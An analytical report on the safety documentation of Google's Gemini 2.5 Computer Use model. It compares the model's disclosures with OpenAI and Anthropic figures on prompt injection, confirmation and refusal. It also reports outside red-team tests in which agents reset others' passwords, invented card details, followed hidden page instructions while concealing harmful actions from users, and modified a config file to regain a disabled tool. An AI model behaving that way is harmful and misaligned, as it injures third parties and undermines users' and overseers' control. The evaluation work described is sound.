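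*Gemini 2.5* also describes Pro as less resilient than Flash and attributes this to Pro's greater capabilities. Pro was less resilient to Actor Critic and Beam Search, but TAP succeeded more often against Flash. Results for one kind of prompt injection poorly predicted results for another, even though the model, the inbox and the secret were the same. They are even less likely to predict what happens after further training, when the model works from screenshots and has eleven more functions.

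Experiments with computer-use agents fit this pattern. *RiOSWorld* in 2025 and tests by Ding and colleagues in 2026 both found that agents caused harm nobody had asked for. A test of whether a model refuses requests in chat would miss such harm.

Google could have narrowed this gap with little extra work. The content tests are automated, and Google ran them again for each of the general Flash models in the table above. The email test needed two functions and synthetic conversations, and a browser version would have needed web pages with hidden instructions. Given the testing the card describes, Google may well have had such results in October 2025. A sentence such as "content-safety scores were within two points of Gemini 2.5 Pro's" would have made the reliance on the base model much more convincing.

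### Bankston's warning

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had foreseen this situation six months earlier. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, describes the dispute. Google had published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model as a preview. Bankston called the documentation "meager" and objected that it lacked key results, such as details of red teaming.

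A Google spokesperson told the magazine that the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Google DeepMind stated the same policy in the May card, promising a technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. Bankston said this might mean that Google would stop publishing separate results for models fine-tuned, or trained further, for a narrower purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. According to Kahn and Nolan, he considered this potentially dangerous because a fine-tuned model can behave very differently from its base model.

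The Computer Use model fits his description closely. Google trained a finished model further for a narrower purpose, released it as a preview that the family's technical report does not cover, and published no separate safety scores. One report per family works reasonably well when the models differ mainly in size and speed, but badly when one of them can make purchases.

Google didn't do everything Bankston feared. It published the Computer Use card on launch day, a clear improvement on April, and the card discusses risks specific to the model. The policy also didn't prevent Google from giving results for individual models. The Gemini 2.5 Flash card borrows Gemini 2.5 Pro's frontier safety results, on the grounds that Flash is less capable, but it has its own table of content-safety scores. The Computer Use card borrows Gemini 2.5 Pro's content-safety results as well.

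### Computer use in later model cards

The general Flash models have since taken over computer use, but their model cards contain no safety results for it. The cards do report how well the models operate a computer. This table shows their scores on two versions of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. Scores from different versions aren't comparable.

| Card | Date | Computer-use capability | Computer-use safety |
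|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 78.4% on OSWorld-Verified | None |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 83.0% on OSWorld-Verified | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 47.9% on OSWorld 2.0 | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Named among the areas tested | None |

Timing explains part of this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) came out in December, about six weeks before that model gained the computer use tool. It reports only content safety, tone and refusals, and a summary of human red teaming. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card also came out about five weeks before that model gained the tool. Google could have updated both cards afterwards, but in November Google DeepMind's index still gave their original dates.

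Timing can't explain the cards from July onwards. By then Google had announced adversarial training for computer use and built confirmation policies into the tool, so it had something to evaluate. Google DeepMind lists computer use as a preview feature of Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose card came out more than two months after the June announcement. The Next Web pointed out in June that Google hadn't published a comparison of the built-in tool with the standalone 2.5 model. Developers who switched to the built-in tool couldn't tell from Google's figures whether it worked better or was safer.

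The Flash cards do mention human red teaming that went beyond Google's strict content policies and found "no egregious concerns". The cards don't specify what that testing covered, so it might have included agents in browsers.

Google now routinely borrows safety content from earlier model cards. For the safety policies that apply to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reader has to go to the 3.7 card, which refers to the 3.6 card, which refers to 3.5, then to Gemini 3 Flash and finally to Gemini 3 Pro. The same chain leads to the description of how Google evaluates these models. Google published the Gemini 3 Pro card in November 2025, two months before any Gemini 3 model had the computer use tool. Borrowing a list of prohibited content is harmless because the list rarely changes, but borrowing evaluation methods is a problem because Gemini 3 Pro didn't yet have the capability a developer would be asking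 about.

Google's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon is far longer than the Flash model cards. Google's documentation lists Gemini 4 among the models that support computer use, but no heading in the report's chapter on safeguards mentions it. The chapter could still cover computer use, since a section on monitoring could easily contain results for browser agents.

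## Why the card made no frontier safety assessment

Google DeepMind reused Gemini 2.5 Pro's content-safety results for the Computer Use model, but not its results on severe risks such as biological weapons. In one sentence at the end of the card, Google DeepMind argued that the new model was "not in scope" for a frontier safety assessment.

The argument has four steps:

1. People can use the model only through the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use tool.
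2. Its capabilities are therefore limited to controlling browsers and mobile interfaces.
3. The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) does not cover a model whose capabilities are limited in this way.
4. The model therefore needs no FSF assessment.

Google DeepMind's conclusion depends on an unstated premise about what the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) covers. That premise is also the hardest part of the argument to defend, because it relies on an exception that the framework doesn't contain.

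### What the framework covers

The card links to version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which came out on 22 September, fifteen days before the card. It covers five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which Google abbreviates to CBRN
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale
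- machine learning research, in which models speed up AI development and make its risks harder to manage
- misalignment, in which a model might undermine human control (Google calls its approach here exploratory)

Under version 3.0, Google assesses a new frontier model for its first release outside the company. It does another assessment if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities" or performs materially better. Google checks for such changes with general capability tests, for example after a round of post-training. It doesn't have to repeat an assessment that still holds.

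The Computer Use model could count as a new frontier model, which Google would have to assess, or as a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google would have to check for meaningful changes. People reach the model through a single tool, but that doesn't change Google's obligation in either case.

The remaining possibility is that the Computer Use model wasn't a frontier model. Version 3.0 of the framework doesn't define the term, but Google DeepMind's web page about the framework, *Frontier Safety*, applies it to the company's "most powerful foundation models". Google had released a stronger reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in August 2025. It could therefore have reasonably argued, for reasons unrelated to the tool, that a browser model built from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer at the frontier.

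### How tightly the tool restricts the model

The tool restricts the model less than the card suggests, because developers can add their own functions. In its May 2026 documentation, Google wrote that these functions "extend the functionality of the model" and that the model can use them outside a browser. Google's own phone tests already relied on them at launch.

The card's reference to mobile interfaces complicates this, because developers supply some of the mobile controls, such as the one for opening an app. A developer could use the same mechanism to add a function that runs commands on a server. Google's documentation contains no example of this, and a model trained mainly to click and type might use such a function badly. But Google describes no restriction that would stop a developer from trying.

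The model also writes text. The fridge-shopping request ends with a written list of products, and the documentation gives an output limit of 64,000 tokens, enough for a short book. This matters most for CBRN risks, where the main danger is that a model explains something to a person who couldn't otherwise have worked it out. The list of permitted mouse actions doesn't prevent dangerous answers, though Google's content filters should block them.

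### What a browser can reach

Even without custom functions, "browser control" is a broad capability. Programmers can write and run code in a browser, for example in Colab, Google's service for Python. Companies manage their servers through web-based cloud consoles, some of which include a command line. An agent that can type any text into any field can use all of these services if it has an account.

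Carrying out some dangerous tasks through a browser would be slow because the model normally needs a new screenshot after each turn, and a misplaced click could ruin a long session. An agent with direct command-line access would do the same work faster and more reliably. The browser therefore makes these tasks less convenient but not impossible.

A more basic problem with inferring limited capabilities from a restricted tool is that the FSF separates what a model can do from the safeguards around it. Its critical capability levels describe models without safeguards, and it lists "limiting affordances", or restricting the actions open to a model, among the possible safeguards for machine learning research. A restricted tool is a safeguard in this sense. Google DeepMind can consider the restriction when judging whether a release is acceptable, but under the framework that judgement comes after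 the capability assessment.

The framework also covers theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A thief could run a stolen copy of the Computer Use model without Google's API, and so without the tool's restrictions.

One of Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro required the model to notice that a tool was disabled and change a configuration file to regain access. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that an early version of the model succeeded in 46% of 50 trials. This result doesn't show that the Computer Use model could rewrite its own list of tools, which the developer's program sends with each request. But an agent signed in to the console that runs that program might be able to change the program, so a restriction on the agent's tools depends partly on which accounts the developer lets it use.

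### The base model's cyber alert

The base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already passed Google's alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, one of its critical capability levels. At the time, a model reached that level if it could cut the cost of a high-impact cyber attack by a factor of ten or more. Google sets alert thresholds below the critical capability levels so that it has time to respond before a later model reaches them.

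Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't reached the level. It had tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into a simulated server to find a hidden piece of information. Easy challenges are at the level of a college student, and hard ones at that of an experienced security professional. One set tests whether the model can attack on its own, while the other covers skills such as reconnaissance and staying hidden. These were the results for the versions up to June 2025:

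| Challenges that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without human help | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Key skills | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |

The scoring was generous because a challenge counted as solved if any of many attempts succeeded. The agent could also run commands and Python scripts directly, which is easier than working through a browser. Still, solving half of the hard key-skills challenges was a large improvement on earlier Gemini models.

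When a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level. Google couldn't assume this for cyber attacks, the one tested area where Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold. In May 2025, Google DeepMind thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach the critical level for cyber attacks, and planned to test more often. The Computer Use model, a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out five months later.

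Google had already handled a similar case well when it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May, about six weeks after the first version. It relied on the earlier results for CBRN, machine learning research and deceptive alignment (a model secretly pursuing its own aims), but repeated some of the cyber attack tests. The updated version solved 13 of 28 medium challenges, up from 11, and the same four of the 12 hard ones. Google concluded that the model hadn't reached the level.

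The same approach would have suited the Computer Use model. Google may have followed it, since in August it was still testing cyber capabilities more often than usual. But it published no cyber result for the new model, and readers told that the model is "not in scope" will probably assume Google ran no cyber test.

### A better case for Google

Google's decision not to run a full assessment was probably reasonable, for reasons the card doesn't give. Google had assessed the base model less than four months earlier and found that it reached none of the critical levels. The later training was meant to improve the control of user interfaces, and learning to do things like find the right button on a checkout page is unlikely to teach a model how to grow a virus.

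The new model also gave attackers little that they couldn't already get. Someone who wanted help with hacking could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes code and works with ordinary programming tools, whereas the new model has to do the same work by clicking.

Google's stated testing policy also supports the decision. In the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that it tests "at a regular cadence and on exceptional capability jumps". Getting better at clicking is hardly an exceptional jump in a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. Version 3.0 of the FSF sets a lower threshold, "meaningful new capabilities", and operating a browser probably meets it. But the framework's reason for this rule is that a change in capabilities may alter a model's risks or undermine the case for accepting them. A new skill that does neither would be a weak reason to repeat the whole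 assessment.

Version 3.0 also says that Google reassesses later versions of a model only until it retires that model or deploys "a more capable model". Deep Think outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four benchmarks in its card, so Google could have argued that its duty to reassess versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro ended in August. That reading is rather legalistic and assumes that Deep Think was a separate model, not another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

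The case for relying on Gemini 2.5 Pro's assessment is strong for CBRN and weaker for cyber attacks, because of the alert. It has a gap for harmful manipulation, because Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro under version 2.0 of the framework, which didn't include that risk. A browser agent could help a manipulator by opening accounts and posting messages on sites that offer no API, but interface training gives little reason to think it persuades people better than Gemini 2.5 Pro does.

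Later results also support Google's position. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, a month after the card, the newer and stronger Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach any critical capability level, including the one for harmful manipulation. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the original key-skills set, but none of the 13 in a new, harder set. If Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical levels, the Computer Use model very probably was too.

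The card includes none of this reasoning, although Google DeepMind had used part of it for the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such an argument depends on test results, so it fails when a base model reaches a critical level, but the argument from scope would still apply. If Google trained a model that could carry out a major cyber attack and offered it only through the Computer Use tool, the same sentence would exempt it from assessment.

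### The assessment of Deep Think

Two months earlier, Google did run a full set of frontier safety tests on another Gemini 2.5 model, Deep Think, which works on several possible answers in parallel before it replies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) attributes this decision to "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models the company had already evaluated. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, for example, Deep Think scored 60.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%.

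The most serious finding concerned CBRN. Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and Google couldn't yet tell whether it had also reached the critical level, at which a model gives significant help to an attacker with few resources. Eight internal and seven external experts tested the model on detailed attack scenarios. They estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of an attack, but it couldn't consistently get through all of the key steps.

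Google treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution. It released Deep Think with measures to prevent dangerous answers, a system that flags suspicious use for human review, and the option of closing abusive accounts. Before the launch, its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case, a written argument that these measures reduced the risk enough. Google reported in November that it had concluded the model had not reached the CBRN level.

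The results in other areas were less dramatic:

| Area | Deep Think's results | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks without human help | 73 of 76 easy, 13 of 13 medium, 3 of 13 hard | Below the critical level |
| Cyber key skills | 6 of 8 easy, 17 of 28 medium, 4 of 12 hard | Alert threshold still met, below the critical level |
| Machine learning research | Average score of 0.96, where 1 matches a good human-written solution | Below the critical level |
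| Deceptive alignment | 1 of 4 stealth tests, 3 of 11 situational awareness tests | Below both critical levels |

Google made some of the key-skills challenges more difficult between evaluating Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think. Deep Think's scores on the hard challenges look slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's original scores, but it did better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the revised set.

Deep Think is a useful comparison because it produced only text, while the Computer Use model could also propose actions. Google rightly considered how much Deep Think's capabilities had changed, rather than treating its text-only output as a reason to leave it out of scope.

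By that test, the Computer Use model may well have needed only a brief check, but readers can't confirm this from the card. Google DeepMind compared the new model with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on browser tasks but gave no scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can't tell how much the extra training added. The card also doesn't report whether the model's coding or scientific knowledge changed, which would matter more for severe risks.

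### Computer use under later rules

Google has not repeated the scope argument in its later frontier safety documents on Gemini 3. It ran its full set of early warning tests on Gemini 3 Pro, and in the Gemini 3 Flash card it relied on those results because Flash was less capable. Both assessments came before the models gained the computer use tool, so they may not have tested how well the models could operate browsers. The threat models at the start of the Gemini 3 Pro report concern matters such as the cost of an attack and don't mention operating a screen.

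Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) clarified that two versions count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The Computer Use model would therefore count as a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google now checks for material changes in capability after post-training runs, and can apply the same checks to models that are not at the frontier.

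Google does a full assessment only if a model version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google can therefore properly skip a full assessment of a model like Computer Use if it checks the model and finds that browser training makes no material difference to the severe risks. Version 3.1 also allows Google to skip the assessment for some low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. A public preview like the one in October 2025 would not seem to qualify.

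Version 3.1 doesn't mention computer use, so Google still decides case by case whether a new ability to operate software is material. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a team member at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the clearer process but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. That criticism applies here because the framework doesn't commit Google to publishing the result of a capability check, so outsiders might not learn that Google had done one.

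The original argument also assumed that people use the model only through the Computer Use tool. That isn't true of Gemini 3.5 Flash, where, as Quiros noted, computer use is built in alongside other tools such as Search and Maps.

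## What other developers and outside testers measured

Before Google published the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model card in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released safety results for AI models that operate a computer. OpenAI had measured how often its agents asked before a risky action, how often hidden instructions misled them and how often they refused harmful tasks. Google could have published the same kinds of results for its model. Only one published safety test by outside testers seems to cover the model, and it is small and poorly documented.

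### Asking before risky actions

Operator, OpenAI's browser agent of January 2025, is meant to ask the user before it completes a purchase, sends an email or does anything else with effects outside the conversation. OpenAI tested this on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and reported an average recall of 92%, meaning that Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

An average like this doesn't show which actions the agent failed to ask about. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) breaks the results down by type of action. ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with research tools and a command line. Its overall recall was 91.0%, but it asked before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of changes to permissions (on shared documents, for example) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. An agent that sometimes fails to ask about a calendar entry is much safer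 than one that sometimes fails to ask about a payment, even if their averages are the same. OpenAI didn't give the number of tasks, and warned that 91.0% was too low because the test had wrongly recorded many failures.

Needless questions also don't lower recall, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Neither OpenAI card reports how often the agents asked needlessly.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. It didn't explain the calculation, but the figure is so close to the 92% recall that OpenAI may have assumed users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about, which seems optimistic.

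Google could have run the recall test with little preparation. Its card already listed four kinds of action that need confirmation, so a tester could have written tasks for each and counted how often the model asked for confirmation.

### Instructions hidden on the screen

OpenAI tested Operator against 31 prompt injection scenarios. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no defences, 47% when the only defence was added instructions in its prompt, and 23% in its final form. OpenAI had chosen scenarios that fooled earlier versions, so the results are a better measure of progress than of how likely an attack is to succeed on an ordinary website. OpenAI staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one truly concerning.

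A separate monitor caught that one. It scans Operator's screen and pauses the task if it detects a suspected injection. OpenAI tested it on 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions, and it missed one. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. If false alarms were spread evenly, a 50-screen task would have roughly a 15% chance of a needless pause. Google has published no such figures for its own optional detector.

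After a red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI found that the monitor caught only 79%, and raised this to 99% within a day. The fast update is valuable, but the 99% was measured on attacks OpenAI already knew about.

In its tests of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI separated attacks that only distract the agent from attacks that steal data. The table shows how often each model resisted these attacks in a visual browser, without the surrounding monitors and confirmations.

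| Type of attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 | Operator with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent has to go and fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |

OpenAI reported that the newest agent was the best at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse than its predecessor at protecting data. It didn't publish a failure rate with every safeguard on, so the 33% in the last row is higher than users should have experienced.

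Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports results with and without a safeguard. The model worked in a virtual machine on a task such as summarising unread emails, and one of the emails might contain an instruction to forward payroll records to an attacker. Attacks failed in 78.0% of cases against the model alone and in 82.6% with a classifier that looks for prompt injections.

Anthropic described the test as having between 70 and 110 hand-built cases, and the published percentages fit a set of 109. If that is the right number, the model resisted 85 attacks, the classifier stopped another five, and 19 succeeded. The classifier would then have caught five of the 24 attacks that got past the model, which is useful but not enough to rely on. Anthropic's results predate Google's card, which compares Google DeepMind's model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on capability. Google DeepMind could have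 also compared them on this kind of test.

Anthropic later attacked the same model in a browser, using an automated attacker that could adapt over 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against the model alone, 10.8% with the original safeguards and 1.9% with improved safeguards. The model was unchanged, so the lower rates came from the safeguards.

### Refusing harmful tasks

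OpenAI's Operator refused 97% of an internal set of harmful agent tasks, such as buying illicit items. OpenAI also had it turn down some legal but high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, and measured 94% recall on a synthetic set of these. The tradeoff was that Operator also refused many harmless requests. On OpenAI's standard test for needless refusals, it accepted 55% of harmless requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

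OpenAI (2025) reported in May that a new version of Operator, based on its o3 model, refused every request in its tests of illicit activities and prohibited financial activities. Needless refusals fell from 30% to 13% in OpenAI's test. According to OpenAI, the later ChatGPT agent did worse on high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, refusing 89.0% of them compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator.

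The agent chapter of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 card also gives no refusal rate or confirmation rate for computer use. The misuse tests in that chapter concern programming, where the model failed on only two of 150 malicious requests. According to a later figure relayed by NeuralTrust, a security vendor, Sonnet 4.5 refused 86.08% of malicious computer-use tasks without additional safeguards.

This is what developers could find in the system cards, and in Google's card, on 7 October 2025:

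| Computer-use result | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before a risky action | 92% | 91.0% | Not given | Not given |
| Injections that worked on the model alone | 23% | 5% to 33%, by type | 22.0% | Not given |
| Injections that worked despite safeguards | No overall rate | Not given | 17.4% | Not given |
| Refused harmful tasks | 97% | 89.0% to 98.5%, by type | Coding only | Not given |

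### Why nobody should rank these figures

The results for Operator and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second row come from different tests, so their similarity doesn't show that the two were about equally vulnerable. OpenAI picked scenarios that its own earlier models had failed, while Anthropic built cases by hand to cover different attacks and types of data. Either model might have scored much better or much worse on the other's test.

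Even OpenAI's own results differ from one document to the next. Its first two Operator documents give confirmation rates of 92% for the GPT-4o version and 94% for the o3 version, but the ChatGPT agent card lists the same two systems at 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI presumably changed the test or the grading. A difference of one or two points between developers is therefore not meaningful.

The number of attempts matters far more, so a developer can make the same model look safe or unsafe by choosing which result to publish. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model used a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate without safeguards would pass 90% after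 12 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

Some of the tests are also small. OpenAI reported that the injection rate fell from 23% to 20% with the o3 version of Operator, but the test had only 31 scenarios, so the difference is about one scenario. ChatGPT agent passed all eight manual tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake, but an agent that failed 30% of the time would still have more than a 5% chance of passing all eight.

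The figures are still useful. OpenAI could show that one version of Operator was better than the last, and a developer could see that roughly a fifth of the attacks in Anthropic's tests succeeded and plan accordingly. A Google figure would have been just as hard to compare with its rivals', but it would have given developers a starting point and Google a baseline for improving later models.

### OpenAI's release to developers

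Google could object that Operator and ChatGPT agent were finished products. OpenAI ran the browser and displayed the confirmation questions, while Google supplied a model and left outside developers to do both.

OpenAI's release of Operator's model through its API in March 2025 is a fairer comparison. It too was a preview, and OpenAI gave no new confirmation, prompt injection or refusal rates for it. Testers looked for extra risks that the API introduced, and OpenAI reported, without figures, that the safeguards helped but mistakes and misuse by developers remained possible. Both companies therefore released a computer-use API without publishing measurements specific to the API. Unlike Google, OpenAI added its section on the API to a card that already had the January figures for Operator.

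OpenAI was also more specific about the added risks of giving developers access. Developers can rewrite the model's standing instructions, which makes it easier to get around its training. They can also run it outside a browser, where a successful prompt injection can do more damage, and automate spam or fraud on a larger scale. OpenAI carried Operator's prompt injection check over to the API fifteen months before Google offered developers its own detector.

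The Operator card also includes a better version of Google's argument for skipping a frontier safety assessment. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's risk ratings for cyber attacks and persuasion. It then asked which of its severe-risk tests visual browsing could plausibly affect, and adapted two of them. Operator succeeded on 1% of the tasks in the first, which tested whether it could use online tools for biological work. The second tested whether it could acquire resources and run copies of AI models.

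The results partly support Google's view that working through a screen limits a model. Operator often misread long strings of characters, such as DNA sequences and passwords for software. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of trials, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. But it reached the last step of renting a powerful server online in 60% of trials, or 80% with more detailed instructions. OpenAI could tell which steps the screen hindered only because it had run the test.

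OpenAI did even less for the o3 version of Operator in May. It relied on its assessment of o3 and confirmed that Operator performed worse than o3 on biological tests. A similarly small check would have suited Google's model well.

### An outside test of the model

hCaptcha, a company that sells tools for detecting bots, tested five agents in October 2025, including one it called "Gemini Computer Use". It didn't give a version number. The name and the date make Google's new model the obvious candidate.

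The test covered 20 common kinds of abuse, such as opening multiple accounts, trying out stolen card numbers and impersonating a customer to a support desk. Testers asked for each in plain English. If the agent declined, they rephrased the request, and if necessary they tried a very basic trick for bypassing refusals. According to hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025), these were the results:

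| Agent | Cases counted | Completed | Refused | Needed one retry | Needed several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Manus AI | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Google's agent reset another person's password, tried a series of coupon codes and made up a credit card's missing expiry date and security code. It also tried to log in by inserting a cookie, and failed only because it lacked the tool to do so. hCaptcha concluded that the agent was limited by its capabilities rather than its safeguards.

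That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The five retries suggest the agent did resist some requests at first, though only weakly. The report's columns also don't add up, because they list 14 completed cases and three that failed for lack of a feature, out of 16. hCaptcha had a commercial interest in alarming website owners, and ended the report by advertising its own product.

Most importantly, hCaptcha didn't describe its set-up, including whether its testers used Google's API, what standing instructions they wrote, or whether the per-step safety service intervened. Even if the service had asked for confirmation several times, it wouldn't have mattered, because the person answering was the one who wanted the abuse. Confirmation protects a user from the agent's mistakes, but only a refusal or a block can protect the owner of the account being reset, and hCaptcha's notes record neither.

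The report's results for Claude are a reason to read any refusal rate with caution. Claude's agent completed all 18 abusive tasks in hCaptcha's test, while Anthropic later measured an 86% refusal rate for Sonnet 4.5. hCaptcha didn't name the Claude model it used, but the choice of tasks is probably the main reason for the gap. Resetting a friend's password, for example, can be legitimate help, and an agent can't tell whether the user has permission. Developers' own tests seem to contain more requests that are plainly illegal. Google's model might have scored well on requests like those and still have completed every task in hCaptcha's test.

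### Tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent

The closest evidence on prompt injection concerns the base model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, the testing company whose results Google later cited for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models.

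Eight of the 41 scenarios involved computer use. In these, the agent worked on a web page, such as a booking system or moderation dashboard, and the attacker controlled one part of it, such as an advert or sidebar. An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model tested. Attacks on it succeeded 8.5% of the time overall and 16.2% of the time in computer use. The average computer-use rate for all models was 3.13%, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.1%. At least one attack worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario in the final results.

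The agent probably did harm more often than these rates suggest. Dziemian and colleagues' breakdown implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of all attempts across the three settings and successfully hid it in about half of those. If an agent approves a fraudulent booking, telling the user helps, but the booking has still gone through.

There are also reasons to discount the figures. Attackers saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to trigger, unlike a scammer on the open web. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon helped design the scenarios, and Google isn't named as a partner. But favouritism is unlikely to explain the result, since participants didn't know which model they were attacking and a program checked most of the harmful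 actions.

The 16.2% may describe the Computer Use model itself, though this is unconfirmed. The paper lists only Gemini 2.5 Pro, but according to the paper the computer-use scenarios ran through the developers' APIs. The line-up of models suggests a date in late 2025, when Google offered its computer use tool only with the specialised model. However, the organisers may equally have built their own mouse and keyboard controls for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unless they clarify this, the figure should count as a result for the base model, without the extra safety training or, as far as the paper shows, the per-step service.

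Besides hidden commands, a page can mislead an agent with dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-selected box for premium shipping. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested these in *DECEPTICON*, using 600 tasks they built and 100 from real websites. A general agent program running Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for the dark pattern in 75.6% of attempts on the constructed tasks and 68.0% on the real ones, compared with 31.0% and 33.4% for people.

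Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the same constructed tasks perfectly without the dark patterns, so it wasn't simply bad at using websites. It did worst when a page put obstacles in its way (95.2%) or claimed that other customers were buying something (93.3%). The other agents also did badly on the constructed tasks, with rates from 59.6% to 78.5%.

Most of these harms are small, such as buying an unwanted vase with a bunch of flowers. But Google's safeguards seem least suited to catching them, because ticking a box for faster delivery, for example, breaks no policy and looks like part of the purchase. Cuvin and colleagues found that separate guard models and warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the problem only partly and inconsistently.

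Researchers disagree about how far such results carry over to other models. Saban (2026) argues in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* that published injection rates of 42% to 98% come mostly from retired models, and from the weakest model in each study. In Saban's browser tests, none of 140 multi-step attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. This is a good reason not to apply the Gemini 2.5 Pro results to Google's current models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But Saban's objection is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which was built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and released in October 2025.

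Newer tests leave out the Computer Use model. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, none of them from Google, on tasks where each screen is harmless and only the combination is dangerous. In one task, the agent is asked to book a hot tub for a client. Her record says that she is pregnant and should avoid hot water, and a different page gives the tub's temperature. Several agents went through with most of the harmful bookings, though the proprietary models rarely did. If Google did shut the Computer Use model down in July 2026, outsiders can no longer run such tests on it.

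### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as one of only four systems, among 30 widely used agents, with an agent-specific system card. The other three are ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The index records what developers had disclosed by the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and developers' corrections, and ran no tests of their own.

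According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, on the project's website, 13 of the agents show frontier levels of autonomy, and only these same four among them "disclose any agentic safety evaluations". Including Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in the four is surprising, because its model card has no safety scores.

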